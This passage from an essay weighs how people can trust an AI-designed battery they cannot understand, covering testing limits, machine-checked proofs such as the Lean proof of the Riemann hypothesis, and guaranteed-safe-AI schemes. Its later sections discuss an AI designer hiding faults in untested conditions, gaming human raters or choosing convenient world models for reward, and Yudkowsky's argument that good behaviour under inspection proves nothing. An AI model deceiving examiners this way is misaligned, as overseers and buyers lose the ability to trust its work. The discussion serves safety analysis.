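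Engineers might avoid this by combining several less reliable systems, but somebody has to show that the systems fail independently. If two units fail independently, each in one hour out of 30,000, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson described an experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same program. When they ran every version on a million test cases, several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Many of the programmers had found the same cases hard. Several AI systems trained on similar data might also share mistakes, so a battery approved by three of them is not necessarily three times as well tested as a battery approved by one.

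Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the limit another way, also in 1993. Someone who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for *t* hours without failing should give it roughly an even chance of running for another *t* hours. On this reasoning, a cell that has survived two winters has roughly an even chance of surviving two more. To be confident about ten winters, the manufacturer needs a much longer record or some knowledge of how cells wear out.

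These numbers show that tests are weakest where failures are rare and very harmful, not that tests are weak in general. People who can tolerate more failures need a shorter test record. For example, a forecaster who accepts one bad forecast in 20 can establish that rate within weeks.

### Slow harms and changed conditions

The rule of three assumes that a test lasts long enough for the failure to appear. Phenformin, a chemical relative of metformin that lowered blood sugar, went on sale in the United States in the late 1950s. It could also cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood, in roughly one of every 2,000 patients treated for a year. A year-long trial with 1,000 patients would probably have had no cases. US officials took the drug off general sale in the late 1970s.

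The rule also assumes that people will use a product in the conditions of the test. Bitter cassava can cause serious harm when they don't. In parts of Africa, people who eat it sometimes develop konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs. *Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011) cites an unofficial estimate of at least 100,000 cases by 2000, far more than the 6,788 that published papers had reported by 2009. According to *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment*, people in one badly affected district of the Democratic Republic of Congo are supposed to soak the roots for three or four nights and dry them in the sun for a day or two. They often cut this short during droughts or when traders are buying heavily.

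*Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* explains that drought also greatly increases the cyanide in cassava roots. A recipe that has protected a village for generations may therefore fail in a drought even if the cooks follow it exactly, and they could not predict this from its success in good years. Researchers who knew the chemistry could design an extra step, in which people wet the flour and leave it standing so that the cyanide escapes. In two villages in Mozambique, only 30 to 40% of households adopted it, because hardly anyone was falling ill at the time. In the Congo, where konzo was appearing every year, 68 to 94% did.

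AI weather models can have a similar weakness. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and their colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained one on weather records with all the strong tropical cyclones removed. The model then greatly underestimated the strength of the most powerful storms. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the model could apply what it had learned from other regions. Such storms are so rare that a model could predict them badly and still have an excellent average score.

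### Thompson's circuit

A product can also depend on conditions that nobody recorded. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described the classic example in 1996. He wanted a circuit that would distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by giving a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. He used a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by loading a string of bits, and he gave the search a ten-by-ten corner of cells, controlled by 1,800 bits.

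Thompson gave the circuit no clock, the regular pulse that most digital circuits use to measure time. The task looked almost impossible without one, because the circuit's cells react within billionths of a second, tens of thousands of times faster than even the quicker tone repeats. The circuit therefore had no obvious way to measure how long a wave lasted.

The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played both tones and scored how clearly the average output differed between them. It then combined pairs of strings, choosing the best ones most often, flipped a few bits at random and tested the new generation in the same way. After about 4,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the circuit separated the tones perfectly.

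Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. He held cells at a constant value to see which ones mattered, and about two-thirds of the hundred did nothing. A few of the rest had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when he disabled them. They presumably affected their neighbours through the power supply or through stray electric fields, which chip designers normally try to suppress. The circuit also became less accurate when he loaded the same bits into another part of the chip, and it worked well only within a range of about 10 °C, around the temperatures at which it had evolved.

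The circuit had passed every test, but all the tests had taken place on the same corner of a single chip, in the same room. It had come to depend on peculiarities of that corner that the 1,800 bits did not record. Someone who copied the bits onto a thousand other chips could not have relied on any of those chips.

After discovering the problem, Thompson evolved circuits on several chips at once, at different temperatures, and obtained one that worked across all of them. In 1999 he and Paul Layzell explained much of how the original circuit worked. But he knew to vary the chip and the temperature only because he had learned that they mattered. The battery factory may have bought all its powder from one mine, and that powder may contain a trace of another metal that happens to keep the fourth layer stable. All hundred cells would pass, but the layer would become unstable in cells made after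 the factory changed its supplier.

### What a theory adds to testing

A theory helps testers mainly by showing which conditions matter. If 20 conditions might affect the battery, such as humidity, vibration and the source of the powder, and each has only two settings, there are 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. Chemists who know that only three of the conditions matter can test all eight combinations of those three in an afternoon.

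Testers also need theory to shorten their tests. Battery makers can't wait ten years for a result, so they keep cells hot to age them faster. As a rough rule, a chemical reaction doubles in speed with every 10 °C rise. A cell at 60 °C would then age 16 times as fast as one at 20 °C, and seven and a half months in an oven would match ten years at 20 °C. This works only if the same reaction does the damage at both temperatures. Chemists can tell whether that is true of familiar cells, but not of the new cell, where the damage might come from cold and so wouldn't show up in an oven.

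In two 2019 essays, Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, described the drawback of going without such knowledge. He called it intellectual debt, by analogy with the technical debt that programmers take on when they choose a quick fix and leave the proper repair for later. People who use something before they can explain it benefit now but still need to find the explanation, as scientists eventually did for aspirin. Zittrain worried less about any one such debt than about many unexplained things interacting.

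If doctors know how two drugs work, they can often predict whether the two will interfere with each other. If they don't, somebody has to test the combination. Twenty unexplained drugs make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to test, and many older patients take more than three drugs at once.

Zittrain also used a story from Amazon in 2011, when the price of a book about flies rose above $23 million. Two sellers were using programs to set their prices. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, and the other set its own at about 1.2706 times the first's. Each rule made sense, and a test of either program alone would have found nothing wrong. But each round of changes multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.2706, or about 1.27. At that rate a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. The rules were simple enough that anyone who saw both could have predicted the result,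 but nobody could predict how an unexplained battery would interact with a car's charger and cooling system if those also came from theories that people can't follow.

### What testing costs

If tests have to replace explanations, people will need many more of them, and tests in the physical world are slow. One example is the testing of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. This disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug. A first safety trial then enrolled 78 healthy people.

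According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the next trial, phase 2a, tested the drug on 71 patients at 22 sites in China, who took one of three dosages or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial began in 2023, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2025, so a 12-week test took about two years from the first dose to publication. By the end of the 12 weeks, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Each group had only about 18 people, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare side effects.

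About 54 of the 71 patients took the drug. By the rule of three, a side effect that none of them had could still occur in about one patient in 18. The phase 3 trial is larger, with 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment. Insilico Medicine announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose. Even if all 320 took the drug, a side effect that none of them had could still occur in about one patient in 107.

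Other companies have needed more patients. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) describes a phase 3 trial of admilparant, a different drug for the same disease, with about 1,255 participants. The lower dose slowed the loss of lung function over 52 weeks. The higher dose also seemed to slow it, but the effect was not statistically significant. Researchers may need more trials or a better account of the mechanism to find out why doubling the dose didn't produce a clearer benefit.

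Biologists can explain how blocking TNIK might reduce scarring, but the drug rentosertib has still taken more than four years of human trials without reaching the market, so the difficulty was not that people couldn't follow the science. A drug that nobody could explain would have to be tested on at least as many patients.

AI systems are producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI, so the figures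 for science as a whole could be lower.

Checking also takes some of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Mihai Codreanu, one of the survey's leaders, told Gamble that he was surprised by how much time checking took (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, but in the physical sciences, as Gamble puts it, checking the output "*is* the experiment". Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the most urgent question for science funders.

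The manufacturer could save time by selling the battery in stages and using the early sales as a test. It might put 1,000 cells in remote sheds, where a fire would hurt nobody, for the first winter, then sell 10,000 the next year, 100,000 the year after and a million in the fourth. Each stage would give it a tighter bound on the rate of failures that show up within a year. But if the cells only start to burn in their tenth winter, more than a million of them will already be in use by then.

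## The case for relying on machine-checked proof

Tests alone can't reveal a failure that first appears in a technology's tenth winter much before that winter comes, but a mathematical proof could cover all ten winters at once. People could rely on the proof without understanding it, because a fairly small program could check every step. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a machine-checked proof of one of the most famous conjectures in their subject before anyone could explain it.

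### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number *s* and returns another. When the real part of *s* is greater than 1, it is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to other values of *s* in a standard way. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. The positions of these zeros determine how much the count of primes below a given number can differ from its expected value.

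Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, made with Anthropic's AI model Claude, on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The files contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and almost no comments. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge said openly that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and that nobody else could explain it from beginning to end. Yet the day after the release, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

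A proof written by a person and posted the same day as Alpöge's was no easier to trust, even though people could read it. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted the 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the same problem without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that within about eight hours several readers, using AI models, had told Vakil of problems in the draft.

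### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians normally skip steps they expect readers to fill in. In a formal proof, every step must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules. Suppose a file already contains proofs that the square of every even number is even and that 6 is even. One rule allows the checker to put 6 in place of "every even number" and conclude that the square of 6 is even. The checker only compares patterns of symbols, which doesn't require understanding why the result matters. It also doesn't have to find the proof, which is usually much harder than checking it.

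In Lean, a small core program called the kernel checks proofs. An AI system can produce a proof by any method, and the kernel should reject any faulty step. Trusting 17 million lines therefore mostly requires trusting a far smaller program. Anyone can also write a second kernel. Slides from Lean (2026) list several, written in different programming languages, and note that disagreements between two kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

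Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. So by November mathematicians had a recent reason not to treat Lean's acceptance of a proof as conclusive.

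### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) eight days before Alpöge's release. He wrote that people should ask of any such proof whether the formal statement matches the theorem in ordinary mathematics, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and no other, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean.

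The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it long before anyone had a proof, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his argument.

Compiling turns the source code into a complete formal proof, and compiling a very long proof takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the year, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a 96-core machine. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, the Riemann proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented computer. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same result.

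A theorem's content can also differ from what its name suggests if any of the 175,187 files redefines a term. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short "challenge" file that stated the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Comparator, a program provided by Lean, and a separately written tool both found that the theorem in the release matched the one in the challenge file.

To guard against another kernel bug, people ran several independent checkers. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that nanoda accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. The checkers read an exported data file of about 62 gigabytes, so malicious code in the original could not interfere. The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized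 Riemann Hypothesis*, reported no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend.

Several programs can share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programmers showed. But con-leche and a similar checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound. These proofs are an unusually strong answer to the worry about shared mistakes. Maier reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of anything being wrong was "approximately zero".

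### The lines that a person has to read

No program can tell whether a formal statement means what people think it means. To check this for the Riemann proof, a person has to read about twenty lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* prints and analyzes them. In words, Mathlib's version is that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

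The clause about −2(*n* + 1) excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Without it the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. Leaving out such a clause is a fairly harmless mistake, since nobody can prove a false statement unless the checker has a bug. Buzzard gives a similar example for Fermat's Last Theorem. If the statement allows the numbers to be zero, then 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample, and no proof will compile.

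A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is much worse. If someone had allowed *n* to be any complex number, the clause would exclude every *s*, because every *s* equals −2(*n* + 1) when *n* = −*s*/2 − 1. Nothing would be left to prove, so Lean would accept a proof a few lines long, and so would every other kernel. Only a reader who knew the intended meaning of the hypothesis could catch the error.

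Even experts can get a one-line formal statement wrong. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it an arbitrary one there. David Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, in the project that he and Michael Stoll describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), did not exclude *s* = 1, as Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so excluding *s* = 1 makes no difference.

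Twenty lines is unusually short. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, and he thought the best evidence that they were correct was that the proof worked. He also looked at about 290 results by OpenAI that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

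### How much people have digested

In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, written on the day of the release, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. All three had proofs in Lean. The result about fluids without friction also had a proof that people could read. The one about fluids with friction had a paper that still needed proper writing, though its strategy was broadly clear. The Riemann proof ranked last because it existed only in Lean, and Tao expected that digesting it would take some time.

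It has begun sooner than one might have expected. Volunteers first tried to shorten the code by deleting everything the final theorems didn't use, but Jay reports that this would have removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions, one of about 76,000 lines and one of about 300,000 that includes explanations for human readers. An ordinary computer can build the new proof in an hour or two if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib. Rubinstein ran the short edition through six kernels, and all accepted it.

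Page counts are a poor measure of how hard the proof is. The figure of 60,000 pages is Alpöge's second. Landymore reports that he first gave more than 250,000, then called that number a joke. Jay used the larger number to estimate that the short edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages. The same method gives about 310 pages with 60,000. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the short edition packs more into each line. Volunteers also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds tools for it, many of them well-known mathematics that Mathlib did not yet contain.

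With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen assumptions, none of which it proves outright. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and identifies a single hard estimate, from which the rest follows by methods familiar to specialists. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

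Alpöge won't get the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for the proof until people understand it. The institute published its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) on 4 December. According to the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026), formal verification is not enough under the prize rules, which also require that mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.

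But people can already use the theorem without understanding Alpöge's argument. Volunteers combined the theorem with earlier Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

### An older dispute about four colours

Philosophers had argued about a similar case half a century earlier. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, which a computer took about 1,200 hours to check. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could read through and check the whole proof. He argued that people who accepted it were relying partly on evidence that computers work, and that the proof had therefore brought experiment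 into mathematics.

Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, so brilliant that his colleagues came to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought there were better grounds for trusting a computer than for trusting Simon, but that both were appeals to authority.

The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveying isn't part of what makes it a proof. They therefore lose nothing essential if they find another way to check. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians then had to trust a general-purpose checker, which other people had already used on other theorems, instead of Appel and Haken's original programs.

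De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, revive Tymoczko's worry, arguing that proofs matter because people can share and understand them, and because any mathematician can in principle check one without taking somebody's word for it. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because con-leche accepted a 62-gigabyte file is trusting a program. This is a serious complaint from people who do mathematics for its ideas, but it matters less to a buyer of batteries, who takes other people's word for nearly everything about the product. Hales (2026) puts the buyer's side well in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, valuing mathematics most for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation.

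*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) makes an argument that does affect the buyer. Cohn doubts that people can ask mathematicians for answers and leave the understanding to them, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. The battery manufacturer that forgot to limit the gas from a crushed cell had this problem. Even a proof that fully answered the manufacturer's question would not have covered the gas, because the manufacturer hadn't asked about it.

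### Two proofs that don't match

Many AI-made results come with both a paper and a formal proof, but a successful check of the formal proof doesn't show that the paper's reasoning is right. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, published by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen in October 2026, showed why. When an AI system translates a written argument into Lean, it may repair a gap or take another route, and the checker then approves an argument that the paper doesn't contain. Torres reports that the three researchers found this in OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, though the theorem may still be true.

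Alpöge's proof avoided this problem because it had no paper. The battery could not avoid it, because a proof about the battery would concern a formal description of eleven layers, while the factory would follow building instructions in ordinary language. If the fourth layer were three atoms thick in the description but the instructions produced one four atoms thick, the proof would be valid but would not apply to the cell the factory was making.

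Something similar already happens with software. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a proof about Binder, a part of Linux that passes messages between programs. The verification tools could not handle one construction in the code, so the company proved its result about a remodelled version and added checks to tie that version to the original's layout in memory. The paper says that a proof about the code as written will require better tools.

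### Programs that carry their own proofs

Computer scientists found a practical use for proofs that nobody reads long before large language models. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee wanted an operating system to run code from strangers at full speed. The usual precautions were to check every memory access while the program ran, which slowed it down, or to accept only programs from a trusted source. Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* proposed instead that each program come with a proof of its safety, which the operating system would check before running it.

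The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read a network packet but nothing outside it. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer works out from the program itself what the proof has to establish, then checks that the proof does so. If someone tampers with the program on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof still shows that the altered program obeys the policy.

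Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic. Each proof was checked only once, which took one to three milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made safe in other ways. The computer's owner never read a proof and did not need to know who had written the program or whether they were honest.

The battery manufacturer would want something close to this from the AI system, a product that comes with a proof, so that it doesn't have to trust the supplier. But a packet filter is an unusually convenient case, because the policy concerns memory addresses and the only physical assumption is that the processor works as its manual describes.

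### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, extended the idea to the physical world in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their scheme has three parts: a world model of the system's surroundings, which may include uncertainty; a specification of which effects on those surroundings are acceptable; and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, which people can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish a probability rather than a certainty, such as less than one chance in a million of a fire in ten years.

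The scheme requires people to understand the specification and the world model, or at least have good reason to accept them, but nobody has to understand how the AI system reaches its decisions. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. The programme set out to develop languages for writing world models and specifications, to build AI tools to help people use them, and to run trials in areas such as electricity networks.

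### A tank that must stay below 10 bar

A small example shows what such a proof can and can't do. A pump fills a tank with compressed air, and the specification requires the pressure never to exceed 10 bar. A controller reads a pressure sensor once a second. If the reading is 9.0 bar or less, the controller lets the pump run for the next second. Otherwise, it signals the pump to stop.

The world model contains a few assumptions. The sensor is never wrong by more than 0.2 bar. The pump raises the pressure by at most 0.3 bar per second and stops within one second of an order to stop. While the pump is off, the pressure doesn't rise. The tank starts with the pump off and the pressure no higher than 9.2 bar.

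Consider the last moment at which the controller let the pump run. The reading was at most 9.0, so the true pressure was at most 9.2. One second later the controller orders a stop, and the pump may take another second to obey. The pressure can therefore never exceed

9.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 × (1 + 1) = 9.8 bar.

If the controller has never let the pump run, the pressure is still no higher than at the start. This argument covers every possible sequence of readings over any number of years, including sequences that no test would produce. Lean could check it in a moment. The argument would also hold if an AI system had written a controller that nobody could follow, as long as the controller obeyed the rule.

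The assumptions are another matter, and most of them rest on measurement:

| What the proof takes for granted | What could support it |
|---|---|
| The program follows the rule | A further proof, about the code |
| The sensor is within 0.2 bar | Calibration, repeated as the sensor ages |
| The pump adds at most 0.3 bar per second | Measurements on the actual pump |
| The pump stops within one second | Timing tests, including on worn parts |
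| The pressure doesn't rise while the pump is off | Physics, and knowledge of where the tank will stand |
| The tank can withstand 10 bar | A pressure test and regular inspection |

If the sensor drifts until it reads 0.5 bar too low, the same sum gives 10.1 bar and the guarantee no longer holds. A fire in the building would be worse, because air at 9.8 bar and 20 °C reaches about 12.5 bar at 100 °C, even with the pump off and the controller working as specified. The proof contains no error in either case, but it applies only to a tank with an accurate sensor and no fire.

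### Whether proofs can say anything about machines

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody could ever verify a running program absolutely. A proof can establish with certainty what follows from a set of axioms, but a running program is a physical process, and only experience can show whether the machine satisfies those axioms. Several computer scientists wrote furious letters to the journal, though few of them thought that a proof could prevent a hardware failure.

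The logician Jon Barwise gave a calmer reply the following year. He pointed out that every use of mathematics in the world has the same gap, and that engineers who worry about faulty steel test it and still calculate the load on the bridge. Fetzer's argument defeats any promise of certainty about a machine, but it is much weaker against the claim that a proof reduces a question about endless sequences of events to five or six quantities that a technician can measure.

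Experience with software suggests that machine-checked proof is worth having. Around 2010 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, on randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, had a machine-checked proof that most of its parts were correct. After about six years of computing time, they had found no wrong translations in the proved parts, though they did find errors in parts the proof did not cover.

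In 2026, a researcher who attacked a program verified in Lean also found no bugs in the proved code, but found two elsewhere. One was a way to crash the program that the specification didn't cover, and the other was in the underlying software that runs Lean programs. After a proof, the remaining errors seem to be in what the specification omits or in the software the program depends on, so people at least know where to look.

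Andrew Dickson raised harder objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He accepts that proofs work for software and simple devices but doubts they can deal with the dangers people most fear from AI. Proving that a new molecule won't harm anyone would require a far more complete model of the human body than biologists have. It would also require accurate data about the starting conditions, which are often harder to obtain than the equations. And a proof supplied with a machine gives little assurance until somebody has inspected the machine to confirm that it is the one the proof describes.

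Advocates can reply that they don't need a model of everything. Engineers can choose designs that are easy to reason about, as the tank's designer did by using a simple rule with a wide margin. They can also use the proof's list of assumptions to decide what to monitor while the machine runs. For example, a second sensor could detect that the pressure was rising with the pump off and open a relief valve. Neither method works for a drug, because nobody can redesign a patient's body, and by the time a monitor detects harm the patient has already taken the pill. Dickson's objection seems right for most of medicine, but considerably weaker for tanks, chips and power grids.

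### If people can't follow the world model

Everyone involved in the tank example understands pumps. But the battery's world model would include the AI system's new theory, with its unnamed quantities, so the comparison with the Riemann hypothesis no longer holds.

Alpöge's proof uses concepts that few mathematicians have mastered, but these occur only inside the proof, so only the checkers have to deal with them. The twenty-line statement uses older ideas, and the only assumptions are Lean's standard axioms. A theorem about the battery would instead have the form "if the world behaves as this theory describes, then the surface of the cell stays below 60 °C." The theory would then be part of the statement, which no checker can judge and a person has to read. Every step of the proof might be valid even if the theory is false or describes a slightly different material.

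Errors could also easily collect in the world model. An AI system rewarded for delivering proofs could earn its reward more easily by choosing a convenient world model than by designing a safer battery, even without intending to deceive anyone. AI-assisted work has already got past Lean's kernel through a bug. Lean's developers could repair the bug because they knew what a correct kernel should do. The only comparable standard for a theory of charge in layered solids would be the behaviour of real cells.

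The manufacturer could at least ask for a theorem whose assumptions people can measure. The system might use its theory to work out that a cell never gives off more than two watts of heat in the permitted conditions. Engineers could then take this limit as an assumption, like the pump's 0.3 bar per second, and prove with ordinary physics, without using the theory, that a given casing keeps the surface below 60 °C. But they would have to support the two-watt limit by testing, with all the difficulties of rare failures and tenth winters, and they would not know which conditions were most likely to make a cell exceed it.

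People could also rely on conservation of energy, a law they trust whatever the chemistry. A cell can't release more energy than it contains. A phone battery stores about 15 watt-hours, so one that held five times as much would store 75 watt-hours, or 270 kilojoules. The casing would need about 6.5 kilograms of water to absorb all of that while warming only from 50 to 60 °C, and more if the materials in the cell could burn. This guarantee would need no new theory and might suit a battery in a cellar, but the casing would be too heavy for a phone.

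## The case against accepting what cannot be understood

The water-filled casing would protect a cellar even if the AI system had intended the cell to burn, because no designer can violate conservation of energy. Most other safeguards, including tests, lessons and world models, work much better if the designer might make mistakes but would not cause harm on purpose. Some people think nobody should assume this, and would refuse technology that nobody understands when its designer is far more capable than its examiners and may not share their aims.

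### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supplied the best-known premises for this view in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Yudkowsky was thinking of a "pivotal act", a single use of a powerful AI system that would stop anyone else from building one that destroys the world. His argument is scattered over a long list, but it runs roughly like this:

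1. The system considers options that its human examiners would never think of.
2. Its outputs take effect in the real world, which people know only in part, so they can't tell from an output whether the consequences will be good.
3. If people can't already perform a pivotal act themselves, the plan for it must rely on facts that the system has worked out and they don't know.
4. A system that understands its situation can choose what to show people, so good behaviour under inspection doesn't prove good aims.
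5. If the first serious failure kills everyone, nobody can learn from it.

He concludes that if an output of such a system is powerful enough to save the world, people cannot check it first and then use it safely.

Yudkowsky illustrates the third premise with an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knew yet.

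But people often accept inventions without knowing all their consequences. Engineers in the 1930s understood why air conditioners cooled the air, yet nobody knew until 1974 that the new refrigerants could damage the ozone layer. People can also rule out a particular harm without knowing everything a design will do, as the proof about the air tank showed. The first three premises alone would therefore count against much human technology. The argument depends on the fourth, because a hostile designer could exploit any harm that the examiners had failed to rule out.

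The argument also applies less directly to a battery than to a pivotal act. If a million cells turn out to be dangerous, people will be hurt, but the manufacturer can recall the rest and society gets another try. Someone who refused the battery on Yudkowsky's grounds would also have to argue that the harm could be irreversible, or that many such products together would leave people dependent on a designer they could not control.

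Yudkowsky doesn't think refusal would be enough. He argued that if the leading developer held back, others would soon have the same ability. He also doesn't think safe AI is impossible in principle. He wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence, one that shares their aims, in six months.

### Mistakes and deception

Suppose the engineers can list 1,000 conditions in which people might use the battery, but have the money to test only 100. Unknown to them, the battery fails in ten of the 1,000. If the designer made an honest mistake, those ten failures are unrelated to which conditions the engineers choose to test. The chance of missing all ten is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the engineers have about a 65% chance of finding at least one.

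If the designer wants the fault to survive and knows which 100 conditions the engineers will test, all ten failures will lie among the other 900, and the engineers will find none of them, however carefully they work.

They can restore their 65% by choosing the conditions at random once the design is final. This takes almost no effort, and any examiner should do it. But it helps only with conditions that are on the list and that a test can reproduce. It doesn't help with the crushed cell, which isn't on the list, or the tenth winter, which can't be tested in time.

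A good record also means less if the designer may be dishonest. The system's 199 successful batteries are evidence about the next one only if it designs that one with the same aims, and a dishonest designer that wanted people to trust it would also have made 199 good batteries.

A system can also produce work that fails where nobody checks, even without intending to. Urania, which has no aims to hide, designed the detectors that were sensitive only at the tested frequencies. Yudkowsky argues that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns to maximise its ratings will produce whatever the raters wrongly like. Calling this lying would be misleading, but it could hurt the buyer of the battery just as badly as a lie would.

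### The diamond in the vault

The engineers might not need to understand the battery if they could ask the system a plain question about it and rely on the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a system to give reliable answers.

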